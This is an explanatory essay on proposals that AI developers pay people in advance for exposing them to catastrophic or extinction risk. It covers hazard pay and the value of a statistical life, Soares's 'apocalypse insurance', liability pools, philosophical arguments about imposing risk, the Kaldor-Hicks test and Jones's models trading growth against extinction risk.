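# Paying People in Advance for Bearing Catastrophic AI Risk

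## What it means to pay people for bearing a risk

Companies that build advanced AI may be exposing everyone alive to some chance of catastrophe. A few proposals would have them pay people for that exposure in advance, whether or not the catastrophe happens, much as an employer pays extra for dangerous work. The proposals respond to fears that AI systems could escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon. In 2023 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

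The law usually handles danger to bystanders through liability. If a builder blasts rock with dynamite and a fragment hits someone in the street, a court orders the builder to pay. The money compensates for the injury, and the prospect of paying gives builders a reason to be careful. But payment comes after the harm, and it requires a victim or an heir to bring the claim, a court to hear it and a defendant with money. Human extinction would leave none of these. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody can bring a lawsuit over human extinction. Levine (2025), in *AI Insurance Is Expensive*, likewise concludes that nobody would pay if AI wiped out humanity, because no one would be left to sue.

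The gap matters for safety as well as for fairness. Weil observes that once the damages from a disaster exceed a company's assets and insurance coverage combined, a worse disaster costs the company nothing more. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it could not pay the damages a court would award, so the threat of them does not deter it. Its executives would still have some reason to be careful, since they would die in an extinction too. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil grants this but thinks the incentive is far too weak, because their own deaths are a tiny part of what the world would lose.

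### Hazard pay and its vocabulary

Exposing other people to a chance of harm imposes a risk on them, whether or not the harm occurs. Ex ante compensation is payment for the exposure itself. People receive it before anyone knows whether harm will follow, and they keep it whatever happens. Ex post compensation is paid after the harm, and only to those who suffered it.

Hazard pay is the everyday form of ex ante compensation. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for a job that adds 1 in 10,000 to their chance of dying this year. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life (VSL), meaning the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death. The calculation is simply the payment divided by the added risk:

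$1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000

Each worker here has accepted a small risk of death for $1,000. The name misleads many people, because no worker has agreed to die for $10 million, and most would presumably refuse to. If the accidents are independent, there is about a 37 percent chance that nobody dies, in which case the workers all keep their money. A worker who does die has received the same $1,000 as the others.

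A person's willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they would take in exchange for bearing a risk. A worker who would do a risky job for $600 has a WTA of $600 and gains if paid more. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to remove or avoid a risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) derives a WTP from the figure of roughly $10 million per life that American policymakers use. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth 1 percent of $10 million, or $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's economic output per head. WTP is relevant to deciding how much society should spend on safety, but someone who wants to buy the public's acceptance of a danger needs to know the WTA, which may not be close to the WTP.

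Full compensation is a payment that leaves a person no worse off than if the act had not happened. Whether a payment for bearing a risk meets this definition depends on when we judge it. On the day the workers sign, $1,000 fully compensates anyone whose WTA is $1,000 or less. At the end of the year, it has fully compensated everyone except the worker who died.

The philosopher Richard Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, examines this gap through the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a busy flight path. Each person in Jeb's position has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being severely injured by airplane debris. Ten million people are in that position, so about ten will be injured. Debris strikes Jeb, and he loses an arm. Suppose that $1 million is the right sum for a lost arm. The airlines could pay $1 million afterward to each of the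 ten people injured, or $1 in advance to each of the ten million. They would expect to pay $10 million either way, but Jeb would get $1 million under the first arrangement and $1 under the second. Endörfer describes the smaller sum as compensation "discounted by the unlikelihood of suffering harm," and doubts that it is all Jeb is owed.

### People who never agreed

Unlike Jeb and the people whom AI developers put at risk, the 10,000 workers also chose to take the job. A worker who thought $1,000 was too little could turn it down, and the employer would have to raise the offer or find someone less wary. A wage can show what people think a risk is worth in large part because workers can refuse the job.

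People can't escape a system that might kill everyone by quitting a job or moving away. Whoever set the payment would therefore have to estimate what people would have accepted, and anyone who would have required more would still bear the risk. If two people each receive $1,000 for the same danger, one who would have accepted $600 is better off, while one who would have required $5,000 is $4,000 short of full compensation and can't show it by refusing. So the arithmetic of hazard pay carries over to AI more easily than its justification, which rests partly on the worker's consent. Paying people who haven't consented may not justify exposing them to the risk.

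The comparison with Jeb is imperfect too. Endörfer deliberately makes the people in danger beneath the planes a different group from those who benefit from flying. With AI the groups overlap, since many of the people at risk also use the technology or stand to gain from it.

### Where the money goes

Calls to "make AI companies pay" for catastrophic risk cover several arrangements that look similar to the company but very different to the person in danger.

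The most direct form is to pay everyone at risk beforehand, as the workers are paid. One such proposal is called apocalypse insurance, a name that has caused some confusion because insurance normally pays out after a loss. In the online discussion of *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, a reader objected that anything paid in advance is not insurance. The proposal's author explained there that if everyone would die, the "premiums" have to go to individuals in advance, because an insurer holding the money for later claims would never pay it to anyone.

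A government could instead charge the company and spend the money on something else. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a mandatory federal program of this kind for developers whose models exceed a threshold of computing power. A developer would pay a fee for each training run, the computation that produces a new model, based on the run's scale. Trout recommends using the proceeds to help fund safety research. Such a fee could discourage recklessness as well as payments to the public would, since the company's costs are the same either way. The people at risk would benefit from any extra safety it produced, but they would receive no money for the risk that remained.

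Some funds pay only after harm. In a liability pool, the operators of a dangerous technology jointly cover the damage that any of them causes. A proposal in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, would make leading AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what the responsible company could pay. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) favors a mutual insurer that the companies would own. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster strikes. Developers would pay into some of these arrangements early, which can make them look like advance payment, but people who were exposed to the risk and not harmed would receive nothing.

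Weil's own proposal falls between these categories. If an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done much more, Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the worse outcome that did not happen. The example in the AXRP interview is a system that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of ending humanity. With eight billion people alive, those risks come to 100 and 8,000 expected deaths, respectively. The developer would pay for that expected harm through damages spread over the accidents small enough to reach a court. This charges the developer for imposing a risk, but the money would go only to the injured plaintiffs, not to the billions of other people who bore the same risk.

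### Extinction and catastrophes with survivors

The term "catastrophe" covers events that differ in who survives them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable intangible harm. An event could meet that definition and still leave more than 99.9 percent of humanity alive.

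After such an event, there would be people to compensate and probably courts to hear them, but not enough money to pay them. At $10 million a life, a million deaths come to $10 trillion. Weil told AXRP that current insurance policies tend to top out at around $10 billion, a thousandth of that amount, which would cover about 1,000 deaths. A bigger pool of funds, a government guarantee or a rule forcing developers to set money aside could narrow the gap. Paying everyone in advance looks like a poor use of money in this case, because most of it would go to people who turn out to be fine, while the injured and bereaved would get the same small share as everybody else.

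Extinction is the extreme case of a correlated risk, one that strikes everyone together or no one. No fund, however rich, could pay anyone afterward, so people can only be paid for bearing this risk in advance. The argument for prepayment is therefore strongest for extinction.

Even an ordinary fatal accident leaves no victim to compensate, but the company responsible still pays damages to the family or the estate, and other companies take note. Weil points out that American courts, in setting those damages, leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. Extinction would also leave no heirs to collect damages, no company to pay them, and no other companies to deter.

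Weil also describes a disaster that leaves survivors but wrecks the legal system. Those survivors would be in nearly the same position as people facing extinction, since a claim is worth little without a court to enforce it. A single AI system might pose all of these risks at once. A government could require its developer both to pay into a pool for disasters that people would survive and to pay the public directly for the chance of disasters that they would not.

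### What companies and governments pay now

As of December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to pay people for exposure to AI risk. The same appears true of governments, at least in the United States. But several companies and politicians have proposed giving the public a share of the industry's wealth.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval, with a further 2 percent possible each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations," such as workers whose jobs AI makes insecure. When Elon Musk pledged SpaceX stock to every American child and urged Anthropic to give its shares to the public, the company did not say whether it would, according to *Anthropic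 silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans* (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026). OpenAI has proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would pay returns directly to people. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) found in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the companies had not decided how such plans would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

Senator Bernie Sanders has gone furthest. According to *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026), his bill would give the public a 50 percent stake in the largest American AI companies, held in a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion. An initial dividend of 5 percent would pay everyone in the country about $1,000.

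That happens to be what each worker received in the hazard-pay example, but the dividend would depend on what the companies were worth, not on how much risk they imposed. If their systems became ten times as dangerous and no less profitable, the dividend would stay the same, whereas hazard pay would have to rise. The dividend would also go only to people in the United States, although an extinction would kill people everywhere. These are plans for sharing profits, and their sponsors present them that way.

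Writers disagree about whether a share of the gains from AI could serve as compensation, and more broadly they hold four positions. Some argue that developers owe every person at risk a payment in advance, large enough that the person would rather have the money and the risk than neither. Others expect AI's benefits to make up for the danger, or at least to be large enough that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. Economists call this second standard the Kaldor-Hicks test, and it does not require anyone to actually pay. Advocates of liability pools, modeled on those for nuclear power, want developers to jointly cover the damage after it happens. Still others hold that no payment could be enough. Their view draws support from the argument in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* that it is wrong to risk more harm than anyone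 could realistically repair.

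## The case for paying everyone in advance

In November 2023 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, set out the argument for what he called apocalypse insurance. He wanted to show that even a strict libertarian, who wants the state to do little beyond protecting people and their property, can consistently tell AI developers to stop. The argument starts with ordinary pollution. If a neighbor's factory fills the air with lead dust and threatens a child's health, a libertarian can ask for the neighbor to pay for the damage instead of asking for a ban. A high enough bill will push the neighbor to contain the dust or use another metal.

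### A trade with each person at risk

Billing polluters for the damage they cause fails when they can't pay. Shareholders can lose only what they put into a company, so they keep the profits when a gamble succeeds, while strangers absorb much of the loss when one fails. Soares regards this as a subsidy for taking risks. Insurance can remove the subsidy when the risks are independent. He imagines a hundred people, each with a 1 percent chance of causing damage that would cost ten times what they have. On average one of them will cause it, and the group can cover the cost if each member gives up about a tenth of what they have. Soares considers it a kind of theft to take the same gamble with neither the money nor the insurance to cover the damage, even if nothing goes wrong.

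Insurance against extinction would be cheap because the insurer would never have to pay a claim, so a law requiring developers to buy it would barely restrain them. Soares would therefore have developers pay the people at risk directly. If a developer wants to gamble with someone's life, there is presumably some sum the person would accept today in exchange, and the developer should pay it.

Many people would object that they would never sell a chance of their own death. Soares responds with the example of planes flying over people's houses, where each flight has a tiny chance of crashing into one. A strict libertarian could charge the airlines a very small amount for that risk, which would also give them a reason to build safer planes. When the risk is small and the flight is profitable, the airline can pay the person below enough that they prefer the money with the risk to having neither,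 and still profit. Airlines don't actually make such payments, so the example shows only that people tolerate small risks from strangers.

Soares thinks the risk from AI is large and falls on everyone alive, so the price would be enormous. A developer who couldn't pay it would have to stop. The most attractive feature of the argument is that it doesn't require anyone to agree beforehand that AI development is wrong. A company would be free to go ahead if it could make every person better off by that person's own standards, but otherwise it would be taking something from people without paying for it.

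The economic part of the argument does not depend on libertarianism. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* argues that even people who would hate to cause human extinction will take too much risk for private gain, because most of the harm would fall on others. In one example, a customer chooses an AI lawyer for $100 over a human lawyer for $10,000, despite believing that such systems are gradually disempowering humanity. Soares would bill only developers, but they would presumably pass some of the charge on to that customer through higher prices.

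### Borrowing against the future

Soares's scheme is unfinished, and he attaches substantial caveats to it. He would let a developer make some of its payments by promising a share of the value its technology later captures, but he doubts that the developer is entitled to give away the whole future. He also asks how much of the gain a developer may promise if a slightly safer group could deliver the same benefits a little later. The first developer's contribution might then be only to deliver those benefits sooner.

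A reader of the proposal saw a loophole. Suppose OpenAI planned to keep 10 percent of the universe for itself after building a superintelligence and to leave the rest to humanity. It could settle its bill by promising to keep only 9 percent. The extra 1 percent might be worth far more than any cash payment, yet nothing would change in the present and the danger would be just as great. The reader added that if such promises were forbidden, a company without enough cash might have to abandon a project with a 0.38 percent chance of destroying the world and a 99 percent chance of creating a utopia.

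One solution would be to make the promised shares transferable. People could then sell them today and spend the money before any disaster, and buyers would have a reason to judge whether the promise was credible. Shares that people couldn't sell would pay them only if the gamble succeeded, whereas workers receive hazard pay whatever happens.

Soares also describes the price in two inconsistent ways. In the aircraft example, it is whatever each living person would accept. Elsewhere, the premium is the probability of destroying the world multiplied by the value of everything humanity might ever achieve. The second figure would be vastly larger because it includes people not yet born, who can't agree to a trade or receive a payment. Soares leaves open how to bill developers on their behalf.

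Soares uses the trade with each exposed person to explain what developers are doing wrong, but he does not expect anyone to adopt the scheme. In the world he would prefer, nobody would trade with companies that refused to pay, and no one would need to use force. He thinks that Earth lacks the means to coordinate in that way and has only states. He therefore advocates a global shutdown of AI development, enforced by states, until researchers understand what they are doing or people become capable enough to do the job properly. He came to this position as a last resort, after years of technical research that in his judgment had not worked out.

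### A right against risk, and the problem of paralysis

The argument assumes that putting people at risk takes something from them, which not all libertarians accept. The influential libertarian writer Murray Rothbard held that only a direct and immediate threat counts as aggression. His follower Walter Block has argued that flying planes over houses violates nobody's rights. On that view, the airline owes the people below nothing for the risk, and an AI developer probably owes nothing either.

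The philosopher David McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives the assumption a firmer basis by defending his Risk Thesis, that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. This right would explain why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on someone even if the gun doesn't fire.

Such a right seems to forbid almost everything, because people would need permission from everyone they put at risk. Driving to work endangers pedestrians, and lighting a gas stove endangers the neighbors. Soares's practical answer to this problem of paralysis is that some costs are not worth billing for, because collecting the money would be too expensive and would discourage useful activity. That justifies lighting the stove without paying the neighbors, but it doesn't explain why a trivial risk would be acceptable if billing were easy.

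*Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (Sobel 2012) examines libertarians' answers. It criticizes the view that people own their bodies and that others may not affect those bodies without permission, however slightly. Sobel imagines a pollutant released by driving cars, mowing lawns and making toasters, whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. If each itch were as hard to justify as the theft of a kidney, much of the world's economy would have to shut down.

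The libertarian answer closest to Soares's proposal is Robert Nozick's, which allows people to infringe an owner's rights if they pay enough to leave the owner no worse off. Sobel grants that small intrusions would then usually require only small payments. But he argues that the rule fails for someone like the late billionaire Howard Hughes, who is very rich, cares little for the products of industry and is terrified of contaminants. If such a person would refuse any sum for breathing slightly dirtier air, he could make the pollution impermissible for everyone. Payment can also be physically impossible. Before modern transport, people who lit fires could not have reached every distant stranger affected by the smoke. A scheme that had to satisfy eight billion people would meet many refusals like Hughes's, and reaching everyone would still be difficult.

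Other libertarians suggest ignoring risks below some threshold. Sobel objects that this would permit Russian roulette with enough empty chambers, and that many acts below the threshold could together make harm nearly certain. A threshold also doesn't account for how many people bear the risk. Releasing a carcinogen with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing whoever inhales it is far worse if a billion people inhale it than if one person does. Similarly, an AI training run with a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction would look negligible to any individual, but with eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be eight.

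McCarthy and Sobel propose much the same solution, a sliding scale. Every risk needs some good to justify it, and the amount needed rises with the size and likelihood of the harm. Sobel suggests, only as an illustration, that an intrusion causing a given amount of harm might have to produce twenty times as much good. Someone may borrow a tennis racket without asking to save a life, but may not take a kidney. McCarthy measures the burden by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a ten-unit harm counts the same as one unit of certain harm. A Sunday drive produces enough pleasure to justify its tiny risk to people who live by the road. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation is normally so dangerous that no benefit to others would justify it without that person's consent.

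### What a developer would owe

The sliding scale avoids paralysis, but it also gives compensation a smaller role. On McCarthy's account, imposing a risk is permissible if the person consents or if the good sufficiently outweighs the burden. Compensation is a separate duty, which arises because the act infringed a right. McCarthy's example is a man who needs a drug to save his life and takes a little from the supply of someone away on vacation. He may take it, but he must compensate the owner afterward.

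On this account, an AI developer could not acquire permission just by sending everyone a check. A defender of advance payment could reply that a generous check makes the person at risk less badly off and so lowers the burden the benefits must outweigh. That seems right, though the check helps only people who value the money enough. McCarthy also thinks that a person imposing a risk should usually ask first, unless asking would be unduly onerous. Asking everyone alive would be onerous, but a danger this large would justify a lot of effort.

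McCarthy's discussion of how to compensate people is more useful to Soares's side. McCarthy's Direct Payment Rule requires compensation in advance (ex ante), while his Natural Lottery Rule requires compensation for the whole harm after it happens (ex post). If everyone could rely on the promised payments, both rules would leave a person's prospects as good as they were before the risk.

For most risks, McCarthy prefers the Natural Lottery Rule because it is much easier to follow. With a 1-in-10,000 risk, direct payment would in the long run require 10,000 times as many payments. Someone would also have to work out who had endangered whom, and by how much. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, nobody needs to know the probability, because a guarantee to compensate for any harm is full compensation however likely the harm was.

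After an extinction, nobody could honor that guarantee. McCarthy chooses the rule that is easier to comply with, and here developers could comply only with the Direct Payment Rule. He does not discuss extinction, but his reasoning implies that developers should pay for this risk in advance. This is probably the best philosophical argument for the position, because it explains why extinction calls for direct payment when traffic and air travel do not. But someone would have to estimate the risk, which is the difficulty that made McCarthy wary of direct payment.

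### Who would set the price

The complaint that a payment made in advance is not insurance is partly about terminology, but it also raises the problem of pricing the risk. Insurers lose money on claims if they underestimate a risk and lose customers to competitors if they overestimate it, so their premiums carry some information about its size. If a central authority fixed the payments and developers owed them whatever happened, nobody would lose money by getting the figure wrong. One of Soares's readers made this objection, doubting that such a system could discover a price.

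Soares had suggested large prediction markets in which people bet real money. Markets are poorly suited to this question because a trader who correctly bet on extinction could never collect. The reader pointed instead to a bet in which the pessimist receives money now and repays a larger sum later if the world survives. This solves the collection problem, but the optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay, perhaps decades later. The reader could not work out how to turn such bets into a price for the whole scheme.

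Another reader questioned whether a correct figure exists. A probability understood as a degree of belief gives no objective number to write into a contract, and it can't be calculated as a frequency because there are no past human extinctions to count. This is a serious problem for precise pricing. But a government that charges developers nothing is also setting a price on the risk, and a price of zero is hard to defend when the heads of leading AI companies have publicly described extinction as a danger.

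Some libertarians worried more about who would do the estimating. A reader sympathetic to libertarianism objected that the scheme would penalize people for harm that someone merely expects them to cause. The reader also worried that lawmakers would need wide discretion to set the penalties and could abuse it to suppress activities that a free society should allow. The reader thought a version might work with a transparent way of calculating expected harm that most people found reasonable, but considered this a long way off.

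Another critic feared that anyone who wanted to restrict other people's freedom would make up a harm and demand payment for it. One example raised in the discussion was a believer who wants to ban gay sex because God might send a hurricane. One participant replied that refusing to pay for harm you admit causing is different from denying that you cause it. A litterer who accepts that trash hurts wildlife should pay, but a dispute about cause and effect needs a court that both sides respect.

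The risk from AI falls between the two. Many developers accept that it exists, but informed people disagree enormously about its size. An official's choice among respectable estimates could determine whether a company survives. This makes the objection to official discretion harder to answer than the objection to the word "insurance."

### An estimate of $100 billion a year

One reader tried to calculate the bill. The reader took a 0.38 percent chance that AI would cause an apocalypse before 2100, a figure from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The calculation valued the world at 20 years of its economic output and divided the charge into 77 equal annual payments. With world output at about $100 trillion, the sum is:

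0.0038 × 20 × $100 trillion ÷ 77 ≈ $99 billion a year

Shared among eight billion people, this comes to about $12 each per year, or $950 over the whole period. By the same formula, anyone whose actions had a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. The reader found this hard to take seriously, but admitted that people may have poor intuitions about such small probabilities.

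The result depends heavily on the first number. In the 2023 survey that Lawfare cites, the median respondent among more than 2,500 AI experts gave a 5 percent chance of an extinction-level event. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk of catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent. If these estimates applied to the period to 2100, the formula would give $1.3 trillion a year at 5 percent and between $2.6 trillion and $6.5 trillion a year at Amodei's figures.

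The second number is almost certainly too low, as the reader acknowledged, because it leaves out the value of human life. Twenty years of world output is about $250,000 per person, a fortieth of the $10 million value of a statistical life. Extinction Bounties, an online proposal for fining people who endanger humanity, instead multiplies the value of a life by 8.2 billion people and by the probability of extinction.

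*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on growth and existential risk, gives another reason to think the estimate is low. It finds that a planner acting for society's benefit would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to remove even a risk of about 1 percent. For the same risk, the reader's formula gives only about 0.26 percent of world output. The planner's figure is also a willingness to pay (WTP) to remove the risk. The amount people would demand to accept it (WTA) could well be higher, and some might refuse any amount.

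Equal payments also assume that the danger is spread evenly over the century. If half of it came in the first ten years, developers would owe about $380 billion a year during that decade. Under the reader's schedule, people who died at the end of those ten years would have received only about $120 each.

Finally, the estimate covers only the end of the world. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considered 24 kinds of risk and gave each more than a 5 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome, even if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Any charge for those risks would add to the estimate.

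### Later proposals

The closest proposals from 2025 and 2026 keep the idea of charging for risk but send the money elsewhere. Extinction Bounties adapts an idea from the economist Robin Hanson. The law would impose huge fines for activities such as training a new frontier model, and anyone in the world who supplied evidence that led to a conviction could earn a bounty, paid directly by the offender. Extinction Bounties predicts that private insurers would start covering people against the fines. This would bring back some of the price competition that Soares's readers missed, because an insurer would lose money whenever a client broke the law and got caught. But insurers would price the chance of a conviction, which might have little to do with the chance of extinction.

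*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers taxes on AI more generally. A Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others, would in theory reduce the activity to the level that is best for society. If officials underestimate the harm, the tax covers only part of it. The paper also considers taxes designed to fund government regulation of AI and its enforcement rather than to match the harm.

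Governments may have little financial motive to price extinction risk correctly. They often pay for disasters that companies can't cover, which gives them a reason to charge for the risk beforehand. But as Trout notes, that reason disappears with extinction, because a government couldn't pay afterward any more than a company could.

Spending the proceeds on regulation might well do more for people's safety than sending each of them $12 a year. But it would not answer Soares's original complaint that developers are risking something that belongs to each person without paying that person for it.

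## The case that gains large enough to compensate are sufficient

Many economists would answer Soares's complaint with the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Some defenders of AI development go further and argue that the losers will be compensated anyway, through economic growth, cures and longer lives.

### From Pareto's rule to the Kaldor-Hicks test

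The older and stricter standard comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Everyone affected could support such a change, so an economist can recommend it without weighing one person's happiness against another's. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, John Hicks (1939) compared that weighing to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work on different principles. But hardly any reform meets Pareto's standard. As Hicks pointed out, any change in prices helps people on one side of the market and hurts people on the other.

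The example that started the debate was Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had kept grain expensive. Repeal helped people who bought bread and hurt landlords. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeded the landlords' loss only if everyone counted as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied the next year that economists didn't need that assumption. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* quotes his answer that it was enough to show the rest of the community would still be better off if it fully compensated the landlords. Kaldor considered it a political question whether the landlords should actually get the money.

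Suppose repeal saves 90 bread buyers $100 each and costs 10 landlords $500 each. The buyers gain $9,000 and the landlords lose $5,000, so the buyers could repay the landlords in full and still be $4,000 ahead. Repeal passes the Kaldor-Hicks test even if the buyers keep the money and leave each landlord $500 poorer, but it is a Pareto improvement only if they repay the landlords. Pareto himself might have objected to the Kaldor-Hicks test, since Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show that he thought compensation should count only if it is actually paid.

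Cost-benefit analysis is the same subtraction on a larger scale. Sunstein's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* (2005) describes how American presidents had for over twenty years told agencies to regulate only if the benefits justified the costs. An agency puts dollar values on lives, illnesses and even poor visibility, adds them up and compares the total with the cost of the rule. It can't pay everyone the rule hurts, so under Pareto's standard it could approve almost nothing. Sunstein also reports Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling's objection that the totals leave out who receives the benefits and who bears the costs.

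The method doesn't always favor going ahead. Richard Posner, whose book on catastrophic risk Sunstein reviews, used it to argue for aggressive controls on greenhouse gases and other potentially serious dangers.

### Reasons for not paying the losers

Hicks was uneasy about reforms that compensated nobody. He wrote that economic progress had left behind "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name." But he did not think losers should always receive compensation, and defenders of the test give several reasons for not requiring it.

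One is that transfers are costly, because almost any way of raising the money, such as a new tax, also affects how much people produce. If compensating the landlords destroyed $6,000 of output, the hundred people would have less in total than before repeal. Hicks concluded that an economist should judge a reform together with its compensation, and might have to reject some reforms whose gains are small.

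Sending money to eight billion people would be expensive, and if the expense used up the whole gain from AI, the winners could not have compensated the losers. That would greatly weaken the claim that they could have. AI's defenders also expect its gains to be enormous, and the larger the gains, the less the cost of delivering the money can excuse developers from paying anything.

Defenders also argue that governments can choose the policies that create the most wealth and then share it through taxes and benefits. A poor person could get help whichever policy had caused the hardship. This approach was supposed to make advance payment unnecessary, but nobody would be left to tax or help after an extinction, so the government would still have to redistribute the money beforehand.

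Another argument, which Hicks's article does not make, is that losses average out, because someone who loses from one policy will probably gain from others. Suppose that each of 100 independent policies has an even chance of giving a person $300 or costing them $200. The person can expect to end up $5,000 ahead and has less than a 2 percent chance of losing overall. Extinction risks don't average out, because a person killed by one policy can't gain from the next, and each additional risk makes extinction more likely. If humanity took a 1 percent risk of extinction 100 times, it would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving.

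Hicks also mentions an argument he attributes to the "hard-boiled", that people should have allowed for the risk of losing. He thought this was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as inventions. A weaver who fears a new machine can save money or learn another trade. Nobody can prepare for extinction that way, so the argument doesn't apply to it, even though AI is an invention.

### How the test can approve a change and its reversal

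The test also has a logical flaw, which the economist Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941. A change can pass the test, and once the change has happened, reversing it can pass too.

Suppose that under policy A, Adam has four loaves of bread and Eve has one bottle of wine. Under policy B, Adam has one loaf and Eve has four bottles. Both like variety. Adam would rather have one loaf and two bottles than four loaves, and Eve would rather have two loaves and one bottle than four bottles.

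Moving from A to B hurts Adam, but Eve could give him two bottles. He would then prefer his position to the one he had under A, and Eve would still have two bottles instead of one, so the move passes the test. Moving from B back to A hurts Eve, but Adam could give her two loaves. She would then prefer her position to the four bottles she had under B, and Adam would still have two loaves instead of one. The return therefore passes too, a kind of result Scitovsky called absurd.

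Actual payment would remove the puzzle in this example. Once Eve had handed over the two bottles, both would be better off than under A, and neither would want to return to it.

Scitovsky's remedy was to require that a change pass the test and that its reversal fail. Feldman explains that Paul Samuelson wanted a stricter rule that would compare every distribution possible under one policy with every distribution possible under the other. Measuring gains in money instead of goods doesn't solve the problem either. Economists often measure a person's gain by the most money they could give up after a change and still be as well off as before. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that the sum of these gains can be positive both for a change and for its reversal. Later work found that this contradiction is normal whenever relative prices change and people respond by buying more of what has become cheaper.

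Feldman calls all of these criteria "fundamentally disappointing" for a theorist who wants a consistent method. Applied economists have to hope that relative prices don't change too much, which is often reasonable for a new road or a limit on one pollutant. But advanced AI could cut the price of legal advice a hundredfold, as in AI Impacts' example, while land stayed as scarce as before. The paradox concerns only the futures in which people survive, because nobody can undo an extinction. Even so, anyone using the test to compare fast and slow AI development would be using it under the conditions where it is least reliable.

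### Growth as repayment

When economists apply the test to deadly risks, they usually count the risk of death beforehand and not the deaths themselves. Their choice makes an enormous difference. In the simplest model in Linnerooth (1979), in *The Value of Human Life*, a person's expected utility is the probability of surviving multiplied by the utility of what they consume:

Expected utility = P × U(C)

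If the chance of survival (P) falls, consumption (C) has to rise to make up for it. Suppose that utility rises with the square root of consumption. Someone facing a 1 percent risk of death would then need about 2 percent more consumption to keep the same expected utility. At a 50 percent risk they would need four times their original consumption, and at 90 percent a hundred times. Linnerooth notes that no sum could fully compensate a person for certain and immediate death. A compensation test could therefore be met only if it were applied before an extinction.

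Applying the test in advance also changes who the winners and losers are. Everyone alive would face the danger and might share in the benefits. If each person preferred the danger with the benefits to having neither, AI development would meet even Pareto's standard, judged in advance. Nobody would need to send any money, because the possible benefits would compensate people in kind.

Two years before estimating how much society should spend on reducing the danger, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much danger economic growth could justify. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent for every year people use it, and each year of use carries some chance of extinction. He puts a year of American life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. People should keep using the AI as long as:

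annual risk of extinction × value of a year of life < annual growth

With a 1 percent annual risk, the cost at the start is 1 percent times six, or 6 percent of consumption, and the benefit is 10 percent. With a 2 percent risk, the cost is 12 percent, so people should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the tradeoff.

How long people should keep running the AI at a 1 percent annual risk of extinction depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value as they get richer. Economists measure this with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich they already are. People should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses value much faster, and people should stop after four and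 a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk.

Jones's second model has a single gamble at the start. The table gives the highest risk of extinction at which taking the gamble still raises expected welfare. In two of the columns, AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
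|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1 percent risk. A year of life at today's standard of living is worth six units of utility, and no amount of consumption can raise that above seven. If people would otherwise stay at today's level forever, gaining the seventh unit would justify a risk of one in seven, or about 14 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would deliver about half of that gain without AI, so the acceptable risk is half as large.

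Longer lives matter so much because they are, in Jones's words, "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption can matter less to people as they get more of it, but a lower chance of dying next year offsets a higher chance of dying now quite directly.

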